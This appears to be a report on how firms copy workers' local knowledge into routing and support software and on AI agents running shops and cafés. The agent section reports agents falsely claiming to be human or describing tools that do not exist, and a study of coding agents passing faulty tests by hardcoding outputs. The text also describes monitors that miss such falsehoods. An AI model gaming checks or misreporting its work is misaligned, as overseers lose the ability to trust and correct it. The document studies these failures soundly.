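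The teams received 6,112 past routes, each with the order in which the driver had visited the stops. Amazon had rated every route high, medium or low. Merchán and colleagues say the ratings took account of delivery defects, productivity, customer satisfaction and the driver's experience. The teams' programs then had to put the stops of another 3,072 routes, all rated high, in order without seeing the drivers' sequences. A perfect match with the driver scored 0, and a random order typically scored about 0.9.

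*Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021) describes the winning entry. They tested it on 1,107 highly rated training routes with no undelivered parcels. They first used Amazon's own travel times to find the quickest possible order of stops for each route. These routes took an average of 10,853 seconds of driving, or about three hours. The drivers' routes averaged 12,250 seconds, about 23 minutes (12.9%) longer.

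### Where the 23 minutes went

Amazon groups the stops on a route into zones and prints a zone code on each parcel's label. The 1,107 routes averaged about 20 zones with seven stops each. According to JPT Optimization, the winners' website, the zones probably relate to how Amazon loads the van. At the depot, a driver receives a list that matches each zone to a numbered, collapsible bag, so each bag seems to hold the parcels for one zone. A driver who finishes a zone before starting the next can empty its bag, fold it up and move it out of the way. The quickest route on paper may cross into another zone and come back, so the driver would have to search through two bags.

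The winners calculated how much driving time each of these habits added.

| Route | Average driving time | Time added | Mismatch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest possible | 10,853 seconds | – | 0.070 |
| Quickest that keeps each zone's stops together | 11,235 seconds | 382 seconds | 0.049 |
| Quickest that also follows the driver's order of zones | 11,725 seconds | 490 seconds | 0.005 |
| The driver's own route | 12,250 seconds | 525 seconds | 0 |

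The first 382 seconds of extra driving, which come from keeping the zones together, are the easiest to justify. The routes averaged about 147 stops, so this adds 2.6 seconds of driving per stop. If it saves the driver more time than that when looking for parcels, the route is quicker overall, even though a comparison of driving times would make it look slower.

The order in which drivers visited the zones adds another 490 seconds. The drivers may have been avoiding traffic, or following the order in which someone had loaded the bags. The last 525 seconds come mostly from the order of stops within each zone, which may reflect both knowledge of parking and awkward streets and some inefficiency.

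The competition gave teams little reason to find out which, because a team could score very well without learning anything about individual streets or doors. A program given only the driver's zone order would have scored 0.005, close to a perfect match. The choices within zones account for 38% of the extra driving time but only 7% of the mismatch between the optimal routes and the drivers'.

### How the winners learned the order of zones

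For a new route, the program has to predict the order of zones. Cook and colleagues' program searched for a past route from the same depot with as many of the same zones as possible, favoring routes with better ratings. If the earlier driver had visited zone B before zone E, the program penalized any new route that visited E first. If the earlier driver had gone back and forth between several zones, the program did not constrain their order. These rules reduced the mismatch score from 0.049 to about 0.033.

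The winners also noticed a pattern in the zone codes. One driver visited A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, and then A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C, as if going up one column of a grid and down the next. A program that followed such patterns, without copying the zone order of any past route, scored 0.028. Using both methods lowered the score to about 0.020. The version they submitted scored 0.0248 on the 3,072 hidden routes, well ahead of the runner-up's 0.0353.

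Amazon had hoped machine learning would outperform traditional route optimization, but all three winning teams built on the traditional methods. A major reason was probably that few houses appeared more than once in the training routes, so no method could have learned where to park at a particular address. The winners thought a larger dataset with repeated visits to the same streets could capture that kind of preference.

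### Why a good match does not prove a good route

A program can earn a perfect score by copying a driver's pointless detour. Amazon's high rating of a route is some evidence that it went well, but it doesn't show that a different order of stops would have gone worse. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) similarly objects that planning around drivers' preferences does not necessarily minimize the cost of a route.

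For example, the winners calculated that the drivers' routes missed 647 delivery windows, only slightly fewer than routes planned without regard to windows. When the winners made their program keep to the windows, its score got worse, rising from 0.020 to 0.021. The calculations use estimated times, so the drivers may have arrived on time. But if they were late, the competition rewarded programs for planning late deliveries too.

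The routes were also not entirely the drivers' own work, because drivers had started from routes that Amazon proposed. Amazon did not release those proposals, so Cook and colleagues could not tell how much of what their program recovered was drivers' behavior and how much was Amazon's planning process. Amazon's planning seems to have mattered a great deal, since keeping zones together and following the patterns in Amazon's zone codes produced about 84% of the improvement from 0.070 to 0.020.

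A field trial could settle whether the drivers' routes are better. Amazon could assign vans at random to the quickest route, the quickest route that keeps zones together, or a route that imitates experienced drivers, and then compare total working time, failed deliveries and accidents. The competition did not include such a trial.

### Turning habits into rules that people can check

A program that predicts a driver's route may give no clue to the driver's reasons. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, try to recover those reasons in a form people can read. An analyst first lists some rules that an expert might follow, such as "finish one zone before starting the next". The model assumes that the expert chooses the decision x with the lowest value of

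cost(x) − (the total reward for the rules that x follows).

The algorithm then searches for the penalties and rewards that bring the expert's past decisions as close as possible to the best available. For example, if drivers accept a three-minute detour to keep a zone together but split the zone when the detour would take eight minutes, they value the rule at between three and eight minutes. Holani and colleagues tested the method on shift assignments, production planning and the Amazon routes, and found that learning both these values and the rules improved the predictions.

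A manager could show the resulting list to drivers and ask whether it is right. But the algorithm can only find rules that somebody has suggested, and it will assign a reward to a useless habit as readily as to a sensible one.

Workers also falsify some records. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026) studies delivery drivers who enter false remarks about their deliveries, and estimates that this costs the firm millions of dollars a year in lost productivity. If drivers who dislike a tower block keep recording that nobody was home, a model trained on those records could wrongly predict that the block's residents are out every afternoon.

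### How UPS made ORION's routes usable

UPS had written down part of its drivers' routine before it began work on ORION. From the 1970s, its engineers arranged the streets in each area into a "base route", which served businesses early and avoided congestion. They usually kept it for two years or more. Drivers followed it roughly and used their judgment to adjust it to the day's parcels.

The first version of ORION ignored the base route and looked for the cheapest route that met the delivery windows. A team followed its routes by car for several months and concluded that drivers could not use them. UPS halted the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or give it up. The halt probably came around the end of 2006, because the team demonstrated a better version in October 2007, after about ten months of work.

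*UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, which UPS staff wrote, gives several reasons for the failure. The routes changed too much from day to day. They did not account for how the van was loaded, so drivers would have needed longer to find parcels. The software scheduled deliveries to businesses for late in the day, when drivers already had to collect parcels there. The maps also put some customers in the wrong place and gave wrong travel times.

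The team then spent months building routes by hand, at first for a single route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. UPS had been delivering parcels for about a century but had few explicit rules for what made a good route. The team's main idea was to use the base route and past deliveries to work out where each customer usually came in the day's order. In simplified form, the new version minimized

travel cost + waiting cost + lateness penalties + penalties for unusual positions.

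If a shop is usually between the third and tenth stop and a new route puts it 14th, ORION penalizes the route for the four extra places. It can still choose that route if the other savings are large enough. The team also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, because both can cause accidents.

The position penalty let UPS use knowledge that nobody had listed. Drivers might pass a school early to avoid the crowd at the end of the day, and a route that stays close to their usual order will tend to avoid it too, even if the software has no data on schools. But the penalty also protects habits that no longer serve a purpose. UPS planners could reduce this problem by changing the limits on a customer's position, and they revised some base routes after seeing ORION's results.

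In *Big Data at UPS. Interview with Jack Levis* (Zicari, 2017), Levis, who led UPS's routing project, says that when the routes were bad, the team first looked for faults in the algorithm, but the problem was the maps. UPS bought a commercial map and corrected it using GPS records of where drivers parked and delivered. The drivers' handheld computers recorded the location of every delivery, so drivers did not have to describe these places.

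### What ORION cost and saved

UPS spent about $295 million developing and deploying ORION. By December 2015, ORION had saved $320 million, and UPS expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year once all 55,000 American drivers were using it. UPS also expected to cut driving by 100 million miles a year, or about 7 miles per driver per working day. These are UPS's own estimates, but a group that reported to the chief financial officer and had no stake in the project checked them. The company also had good reason to get them right, since it was deciding whether to keep paying for the project.

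Much of the effort went into preparing individual routes. The team first estimated that correcting the data and maps and training the staff would take 17 working days per route, and later reduced this to six. For 55,000 routes, that lowers the total from 935,000 working days to 330,000. At the time of the article, 700 people were working full time on deployment and another 100 were supporting them. Levis told Chiappinelli, in *Buzzwords, Hidden Dimensions, and Innovation*, that deployment took about twice as much effort as building the system.

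In 2008 UPS tested ORION on all the routes at a center in York, Pennsylvania, with about 20 drivers. The overall result did not improve until the team had corrected the data and trained the drivers and managers.

ORION saved money by departing from the routes drivers would have chosen. In one case it cut 30 miles from a route, mainly by visiting two neighborhoods once instead of twice. The drivers' routine made the routes practical, but on average the computer was better at adjusting them to each day's parcels. The UPS article acknowledges that some drivers can do better than ORION, partly because its data are incomplete, and that ORION misses things a person would easily notice.

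UPS still needs those drivers to tell it what has changed. According to Chiappinelli, the company measures them on whether they maintain their maps, follow the computed route and override the system. These measures can conflict, because a driver who sees that a route is bad should report the error but may be reluctant to override the route if this counts against them.

### Spreading skilled support agents' practice

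Customer support is easier to copy than driving, because a chat log contains nearly everything the agent told the customer. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a company that gave its technical-support agents an AI assistant built on a GPT language model. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it.

The 2023 version of the study covered 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). The assistant helped newer and less skilled agents the most and did little for the most skilled. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents resolved about 14% more issues per hour on average.

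Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Generative AI in Action* that these results are consistent with the assistant spreading the practices of more capable agents to others. The larger gains for novices do not prove this by themselves, since a beginner would also benefit from a tool that only found the right page of the manual.

Ni and colleagues ran an experiment at Alibaba in which randomly chosen support agents got an AI assistant. It suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat, and agents could use, change or ignore these suggestions. On average, agents with the assistant finished chats sooner and received better ratings. But their customers were just as likely as other agents' customers to return with the same problem within three days, so the assistant seems to have improved the conversations more than the solutions.

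The weakest agents again gained the most, but the best fifth did worse. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and when the best agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from a chat and replied more slowly later on. Over-reliance is an unlikely explanation, because these agents used the assistant less than others.

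A company could avoid this loss by letting its best agents work as before. This would also help it train the next version of the software, because these agents' chats are the most useful examples.

### Asking workers directly

Companies can also ask workers what is wrong. In *Innovation from Below*, Miszczyński and Pieczka (2025) interviewed 34 employees at two Polish warehouses of an international online retailer that invited suggestions from its staff. Many had been keen to take part but lost interest when managers adopted only minor ideas, such as moving a trash can or putting flowers in the cafeteria.

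One worker took several ideas to a team leader, who replied that guidelines came from the United States and nothing would change. The manager either had no time or told her to write the ideas down. Another worker proposed a way to make the system more efficient and complained of receiving no bonus. Team leaders themselves had to produce improvement projects with almost no money.

Managers also introduced changes without learning enough about the work. They altered a table to save one second per task but did not account for the difference between left- and right-handed workers. Asking the people who used the table a few questions would probably have revealed the problem.

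The interviews do not show how good the rejected ideas were, and people tend to think well of their own suggestions. Still, some of the small changes may have been worthwhile. If moving a trash can saves one second on each of 1,000 parcels, it saves nearly 17 minutes. Miszczyński and Pieczka cite more favorable experiences elsewhere, including a warehouse where productivity rose by 20% after the company began involving workers, but they do not explain how the study of that warehouse ruled out other causes.

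*Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2024) describes a German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees that used workers' knowledge more systematically, but only at the start. The company wanted to use sensors to find wasted time and awkward movements. Its engineers first visited each site and asked workers about waiting times, faulty machines and uncomfortable workstations. They used the answers to decide where to put sensors and who should wear them.

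Workers could easily have spoiled the data. Engineers said that people who distrusted the measurements had sometimes refused to wear the sensors, removed them from the measuring points or deliberately worked slowly. The company therefore needed the support of the works council, the elected body that represents employees in German firms. The company and the council agreed that participation would be voluntary and that the company would keep the data anonymous and not use them to monitor individuals.

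After two weeks of measurement, the engineers and local managers looked for improvements, such as new layouts, shelving and packaging machines, without the workers. The company held no workshops where workers could discuss the findings. Some workers called themselves "lab rats". The engineers said they could not tell from the software whether a process was good or bad, and had to interpret its charts. A map of people's movements might show that pickers keep walking past the nearest shelf, for example, and a picker could explain that its label has been wrong for months.

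Krzywdzinski and colleagues worry that detailed data will make companies less interested in involving workers. Their evidence comes from one company and includes only informal conversations with workers, so we can't tell from it how common this is. But it does show that even Germany's unusually strong legal rights to negotiate over monitoring do not guarantee workers a say in what the company does with the results.

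### Keeping copied knowledge up to date

Even accurate knowledge goes out of date. Levis gave the examples of a changed speed limit and a closed bridge. ORION can send a driver a new route within 30 seconds of a map edit, but someone first has to notice the change and report it.

Consider a database of notes about customers' doors, gates and parking places. If a share d of the correct notes becomes wrong each month, and staff correct a share f of the wrong ones, the share of notes that are wrong will settle at

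d/(d + f).

If 2% of the notes become wrong each month and staff correct half of the errors each month, about 4% of the notes will be wrong in the long run. If staff correct only 5% of the errors each month, about 29% will be wrong. A company that stops asking drivers for corrections may not notice the decline for some time, because most of the notes will still be right after the first year.

Once workers start following the instructions of software that learns from their decisions, new records will consist largely of the software's own choices. This was already partly true of the data in Amazon's competition, because the drivers had begun with Amazon's routes. Similarly, if a new product develops a fault that none of the old chats mention, somebody has to solve the problem without the support assistant's help before the assistant can copy the solution. Agents who have always relied on its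 suggestions may be less able to do that.

A company can keep collecting new examples by letting experienced drivers plan a small, random share of routes and asking them to explain their choices. In a depot with 100 vans, drivers could plan five routes a day. If each took 23 minutes longer than the quickest route, as on the Amazon routes, this would add about two hours of driving a day, minus any time the drivers saved at the door.

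## What happened when AI agents ran shops and services

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on its own decisions. Most agents run on large language models, so unlike a routing program, they can read a driver's note about a narrow gate or ask the driver about it, without anyone first adding a field to a database. Since 2025, a few companies have put agents in charge of small businesses, where the agents choose the stock, set the prices and sometimes hire the staff. The businesses are tiny and some are run partly for publicity, but they are the most direct evidence of how agents handle places they can't visit.

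### Anthropic's office shop

In the first phase of *Project Vend*, in 2025, Anthropic had a version of its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom for about a month. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, built the equipment and restocked the shelves. The agent lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

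Anthropic's December report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), covers shops in San Francisco, New York and London, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what each item had cost, look up past orders and check suppliers' prices in a web browser. It still could not make payments itself, so a person had to check every purchase. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

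Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the agent follow procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to research the price and delivery time before it replied. Previously it had tended to quote a low price and an optimistic date. Anthropic compares these procedures to institutional memory, because they help a newcomer avoid mistakes that others have already made. But the company also changed the models, tools and instructions during the same months, and its employees were getting tired of pressing for discounts, so it is hard to tell how much the procedures alone helped.

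A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less. It refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses. When an engineer proposed fixing the price of a large onion order months in advance, both were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Any lawyer could have looked up the law from anywhere, so the agents' mistake didn't come from a lack of local knowledge.

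Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* describes similar trouble at seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Total sales were over $14,000, but no agent made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in to help. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone questioned whether its promotion was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and canceled the orders. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, reporters persuaded a vending agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

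Another agent, which ran on GPT-5, described in detail a program that it said it used to fill Amazon shopping carts. An Andon Labs employee knew how the business worked and so recognized that the program did not exist. The company also uses AI models to monitor its agents, but these monitors read only short stretches of messages and often cannot tell whether a statement is true.

### A shop in San Francisco

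In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent, Luna, the much bigger job of running a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It manages the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

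Luna got the shop ready for opening day but did not schedule anyone to work, according to SFist (2026). In the first two weeks it also placed large, unnecessary orders and predicted that it could turn a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. A reporter who visited the store found many candles, four copies of a book about mushrooms and no price tags, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

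By September, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and the shop was earning far less than the AI model cost to run, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot. SFGate's reporter tried to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, from the shop's fridge. The clerk wasn't allowed to sell it, so the reporter had to order it from Luna by phone, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

Slashdot also quotes an IEEE Spectrum interview with a clerk, who said it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI went through a checklist. Luna sometimes told the clerk to check something in the back room, and the clerk ignored the instruction when following it would have left the sales floor unattended. In photos of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to remove it. The clerk still called Luna a decent manager and praised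 its flexibility about time off. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also reports that the staff are satisfied.

The clerk's refusals probably did Luna no harm and may have prevented some theft. But a clerk who quietly ignores bad instructions makes the agent look better at its job than it is, just as packers and pickers hide a warehouse system's errors by fixing them.

Luna also lost track of an attendance policy it had written, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action for months. Andon Labs then told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

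It is unclear how much of the shop Luna runs. According to Fortune (2026), Petersson describes the company's approach as having no human "decision-makers", although people still do the physical work. A post in the agent's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, says that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks a human "Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. SFGate's reporter thought people still had to approve everything. The agent's account is weak evidence, because other agents at Andon Labs made up tools and colleagues. Andon Labs also has a commercial interest, since in September it announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the startup.

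### A café in Stockholm

In the same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Mona had a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. Human baristas make and serve the coffee. The café drew 50 to 80 customers a day, though many came out of curiosity, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first few weeks, but that less than $5,000 of the original budget remained. New cafés often spend heavily before they earn much, so these figures are weak evidence of Mona's ability.

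Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. The staff told Mona they couldn't cook them. Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves.

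Mona applied to the police for permission to put seats outside and enclosed a sketch of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision. When Mona made ordering mistakes, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. Willison objects that the suppliers and the police never agreed to take part in the experiment, and thinks a person should approve any message that affects outsiders. The café's accounts don't include the extra work that Mona's ignorance caused for the suppliers and the police.

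Mona also caused problems for the staff. A barista told the news agency AFP that the salary was good, but that Mona sent messages at all hours of the night, forgot holiday requests and regularly asked the barista to pay for purchases.

The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame". The shelf is also a useful record of errors, because people who work around a mistake rarely leave a record of it.

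### What the agents could find out

Older operations software could not have learned that the café lacked a stove unless somebody had entered the kitchen's equipment as data. Mona learned it from one sentence by a barista, which in Jensen and Meckling's terms makes the knowledge much easier to transfer. But the barista told Mona only after the eggs had arrived, because Mona had not asked beforehand and the baristas had no reason to mention something so obvious. An agent that can ask about anything still has to work out which of its assumptions to check.

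Cameras have a similar limitation. Luna's photos gave it more information about the shop floor than a warehouse management system gets from a barcode scan, but they did not show that the round object was part of the building. The clerk knew this from standing next to the object and could explain it. Luna kept asking, so either nobody corrected it or it did not keep the correction.

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so a note that an agent writes to itself affects a decision only if the agent loads it again at the right moment. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) says the staff handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's working memory. The handbook must still have been stored somewhere, since Luna found the policy when Andon Labs told it to look. A company that stores its drivers' knowledge in an agent's notes could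 have the same problem, so it would need to check both that the notes are correct and that the agent uses them.

An agent can also hire people to work on site. Mona and Luna both interviewed and hired staff. Besides carrying out instructions, these employees noticed that the eggs were useless and that the floor could not be left empty. Mona could also have asked a barista to photograph the street before applying for the permit. Hiring staff may be the best way for an agent to get local knowledge, but it depends on keeping knowledgeable people in the business. They may stop reporting problems if the agent ignores their reports or asks them to pay for supplies.

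The best evidence that these abilities help comes from Project Vend, where the agent did better once it had a procedure for using records of its costs and customers, and those records were easy to store. None of these trials compared the same agent with and without cameras or staff to consult. Andon Labs could test the effect of consulting staff fairly easily by having Mona show a random half of its orders to the baristas before placing them, and comparing how much the café throws away from each half.

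Better local knowledge would also not have prevented the most expensive mistakes. An agent doesn't need to know anything about a particular office to recognize that a vending machine should not sell a car for $1. Anthropic suspects that many of its agents' problems came from training them to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Fainstein's *How We Built a Self-Governing AI Company (No Human Employees)* describes a company in which Claude agents held all the executive posts and managed a budget of $137. After three months it had one product and no revenue, even though it had no physical premises that the agents could misunderstand. Anthropic has also released stronger models than the one Luna used, and these may have better judgment even without more local knowledge.

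### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Two larger companies replaced customer service staff with AI and then changed course. The published explanations mostly concern demand and quality, so the reversals don't clearly show that the companies had lost know-how they needed.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized, reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment had not considered everything relevant.

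Even the bank's own figure gave weak support for the cuts. If 45 people each work 38 hours a week, they have 1,710 hours in total, or about 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. If an average call takes ten minutes, the bot saved the work of about nine people. The bank seems to have misjudged how much work there was, and the people answering the phones could probably have told it so. It reversed the cuts within weeks, too soon for much knowledge to have faded, so it probably failed to use local knowledge rather than losing it.

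Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant for much of the work but began a pilot to recruit remote staff so that customers could always reach a person.

Lost know-how can lower the quality of service. If experienced agents knew how to calm a customer whose refund had gone missing and the assistant didn't, service would get worse when those agents left. But customers may also prefer to talk to a person, however good the assistant's answers are. To distinguish between these explanations, Klarna would have to compare the assistant, new recruits and experienced agents on the same kinds of problems. If the new recruits satisfied customers as well as the experienced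 agents did, lost know-how would be an unlikely explanation. Klarna has not published such a comparison.

### How agents learned to cheat from each other

Warehouse workers learn workarounds by watching their colleagues, and agents that can see each other's work may do the same. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The workaround studied was reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. About 80% of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which has no connection with the shop manager in San Francisco.

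Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests for it was wrong. For example, if the program should add two numbers and a test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5, a correct program fails that test. An honest agent can submit the correct program anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent breaks the instructions by adding a line that returns 5 for 2 + 2.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their submissions, which a program labeled "accepted" if they passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. A sentence in the team instructions seems to have caused this. It told agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and instructions without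 the sentence.

In the later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of this gap may arise because some problems are easier to cheat on, which makes agents working on them more likely both to see a cheat and to write one. Vaid avoided this in another experiment by deciding in advance how many accepted cheats each agent would see.

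| Model | Cheated after seeing no accepted cheat | After seeing one | After seeing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Catching cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated, perhaps because even a rejected cheat shows how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. When the record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In a separate experiment where the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

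The agents cheated much as an Amazon picker did by scanning copied barcodes instead of going to the shelf. The pass rate alone doesn't reveal that the test is wrong. The agents had less excuse than the picker because their instructions gave them an honest way to report the problem.

Cheating spread quickly among the agents but did not always last. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the same agents moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule. In a different experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on their next problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was small, at 39% compared with 32%. An informal practice among people can survive for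 years, like the temporary procedure for the factory's new grinding machine, but Vaid's agents mostly needed to have an example in front of them to keep cheating.

Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often such habits arise in agents that companies use. The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test, so a person would have known exactly what to fix.

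## What this predicts about overseeing AI agents that run organizations

Oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. A company that puts an AI agent in charge of a warehouse will probably keep someone to oversee it. That person will need accurate reports, knowledge of the work, and the authority to intervene. Companies that centralized decisions in ordinary software often weakened all three, and their experience supports five predictions about agents.

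### Why oversight often fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants where computers handled normal operations and people watched for trouble. A company automates a task because a computer does it better than a person, then asks a person to check the computer, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The computer applies its rules faster, and to more variables, than anyone can follow. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, and that judgment is a poor check if the company automated the task because human judgment wasn't good enough.

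Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When the automation fails, the operator has to take over in unusual conditions with skills that have faded. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

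*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that the problems remained, even though machines have become more reliable since then. But many overseers don't have to react within seconds. If an agent orders 6,000 napkins, somebody may have a day to cancel the order, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. The argument therefore applies more to staffing changes made every few minutes than to signing a lease.

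*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some let officials override the algorithm at their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the algorithm and don't rely on it too much. Green found little evidence that any of these approaches works. London police judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms' advice to release defendants, which put more people in jail before trial.

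Oversight rules can also shift blame to the human overseer. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man over a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A company could likewise blame a shift manager for approving one bad decision out of the hundreds an agent makes. Green proposes instead that an agency show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then review the agency's justification.

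Much of Green's evidence concerns people who are worse than an algorithm at using the information in front of them, but workers on site may have information that the algorithm lacks. The emergency-room doctors in Alur and colleagues' study made worse decisions than a simple score but still knew something the score left out. Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Oversight can work in some places, so a company needs to test whether its own overseers catch mistakes.

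### Prediction 1: results will look best while people are still repairing the agent's mistakes

Managers see few of a warehouse system's errors while workers keep fixing them, and the clerk at Andon Market hid some of Luna's mistakes in the same way. If an agent stays the same, its results should therefore look better while experienced staff work around its mistakes than after those staff leave.

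Agents can also hide problems by compensating for them. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way until the problem is out of control. For example, if a supplier's goods increasingly arrive broken, an agent might order a little extra. The shelves stay full and the sales report looks normal until the breakages exceed the extra orders.

The prediction may fail because agents improve quickly, and a company might install a better model before its experienced staff leave. But the improvement would have to be large. If the share of errors that staff repair drops from 90% to 45%, as in the earlier warehouse example, the agent's error rate has to fall from 10% to about 1.8% to keep the visible failure rate at 1%.

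A company with many sites could test this by running the same version of the agent at all of them. If sites with experienced staff did no better than similar sites with new staff, the prediction would be wrong.

### Prediction 2: a falling override rate will be a poor sign of better decisions

Amazon's internal documents treated a fall in manual staffing changes as a measure of success. But an overseer corrects a mistake only after noticing it and feeling able to act. The table shows how three changes could each halve the override rate, assuming overseers never override a correct decision.

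| What has changed | Agent's error rate | Errors noticed | Noticed errors overridden | Override rate | Decisions left wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 80% | 100% | 8% | 2% |
| The agent has improved | 5% | 80% | 100% | 4% | 1% |
| Overseers know less | 10% | 40% | 100% | 4% | 6% |
| Overseers have less authority | 10% | 80% | 50% | 4% | 6% |

Programmers who review code written by AI agents already seem to become less strict as they do more reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that their approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The agents' proposed changes had not become smaller, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period. A separate analysis of 343 reviewers linked the rise to each person's experience rather than to the date, so improvements in the agents are a less likely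 explanation. The reviewers may still have learned which changes were safe to approve, so the higher approval rate doesn't prove they missed more errors.

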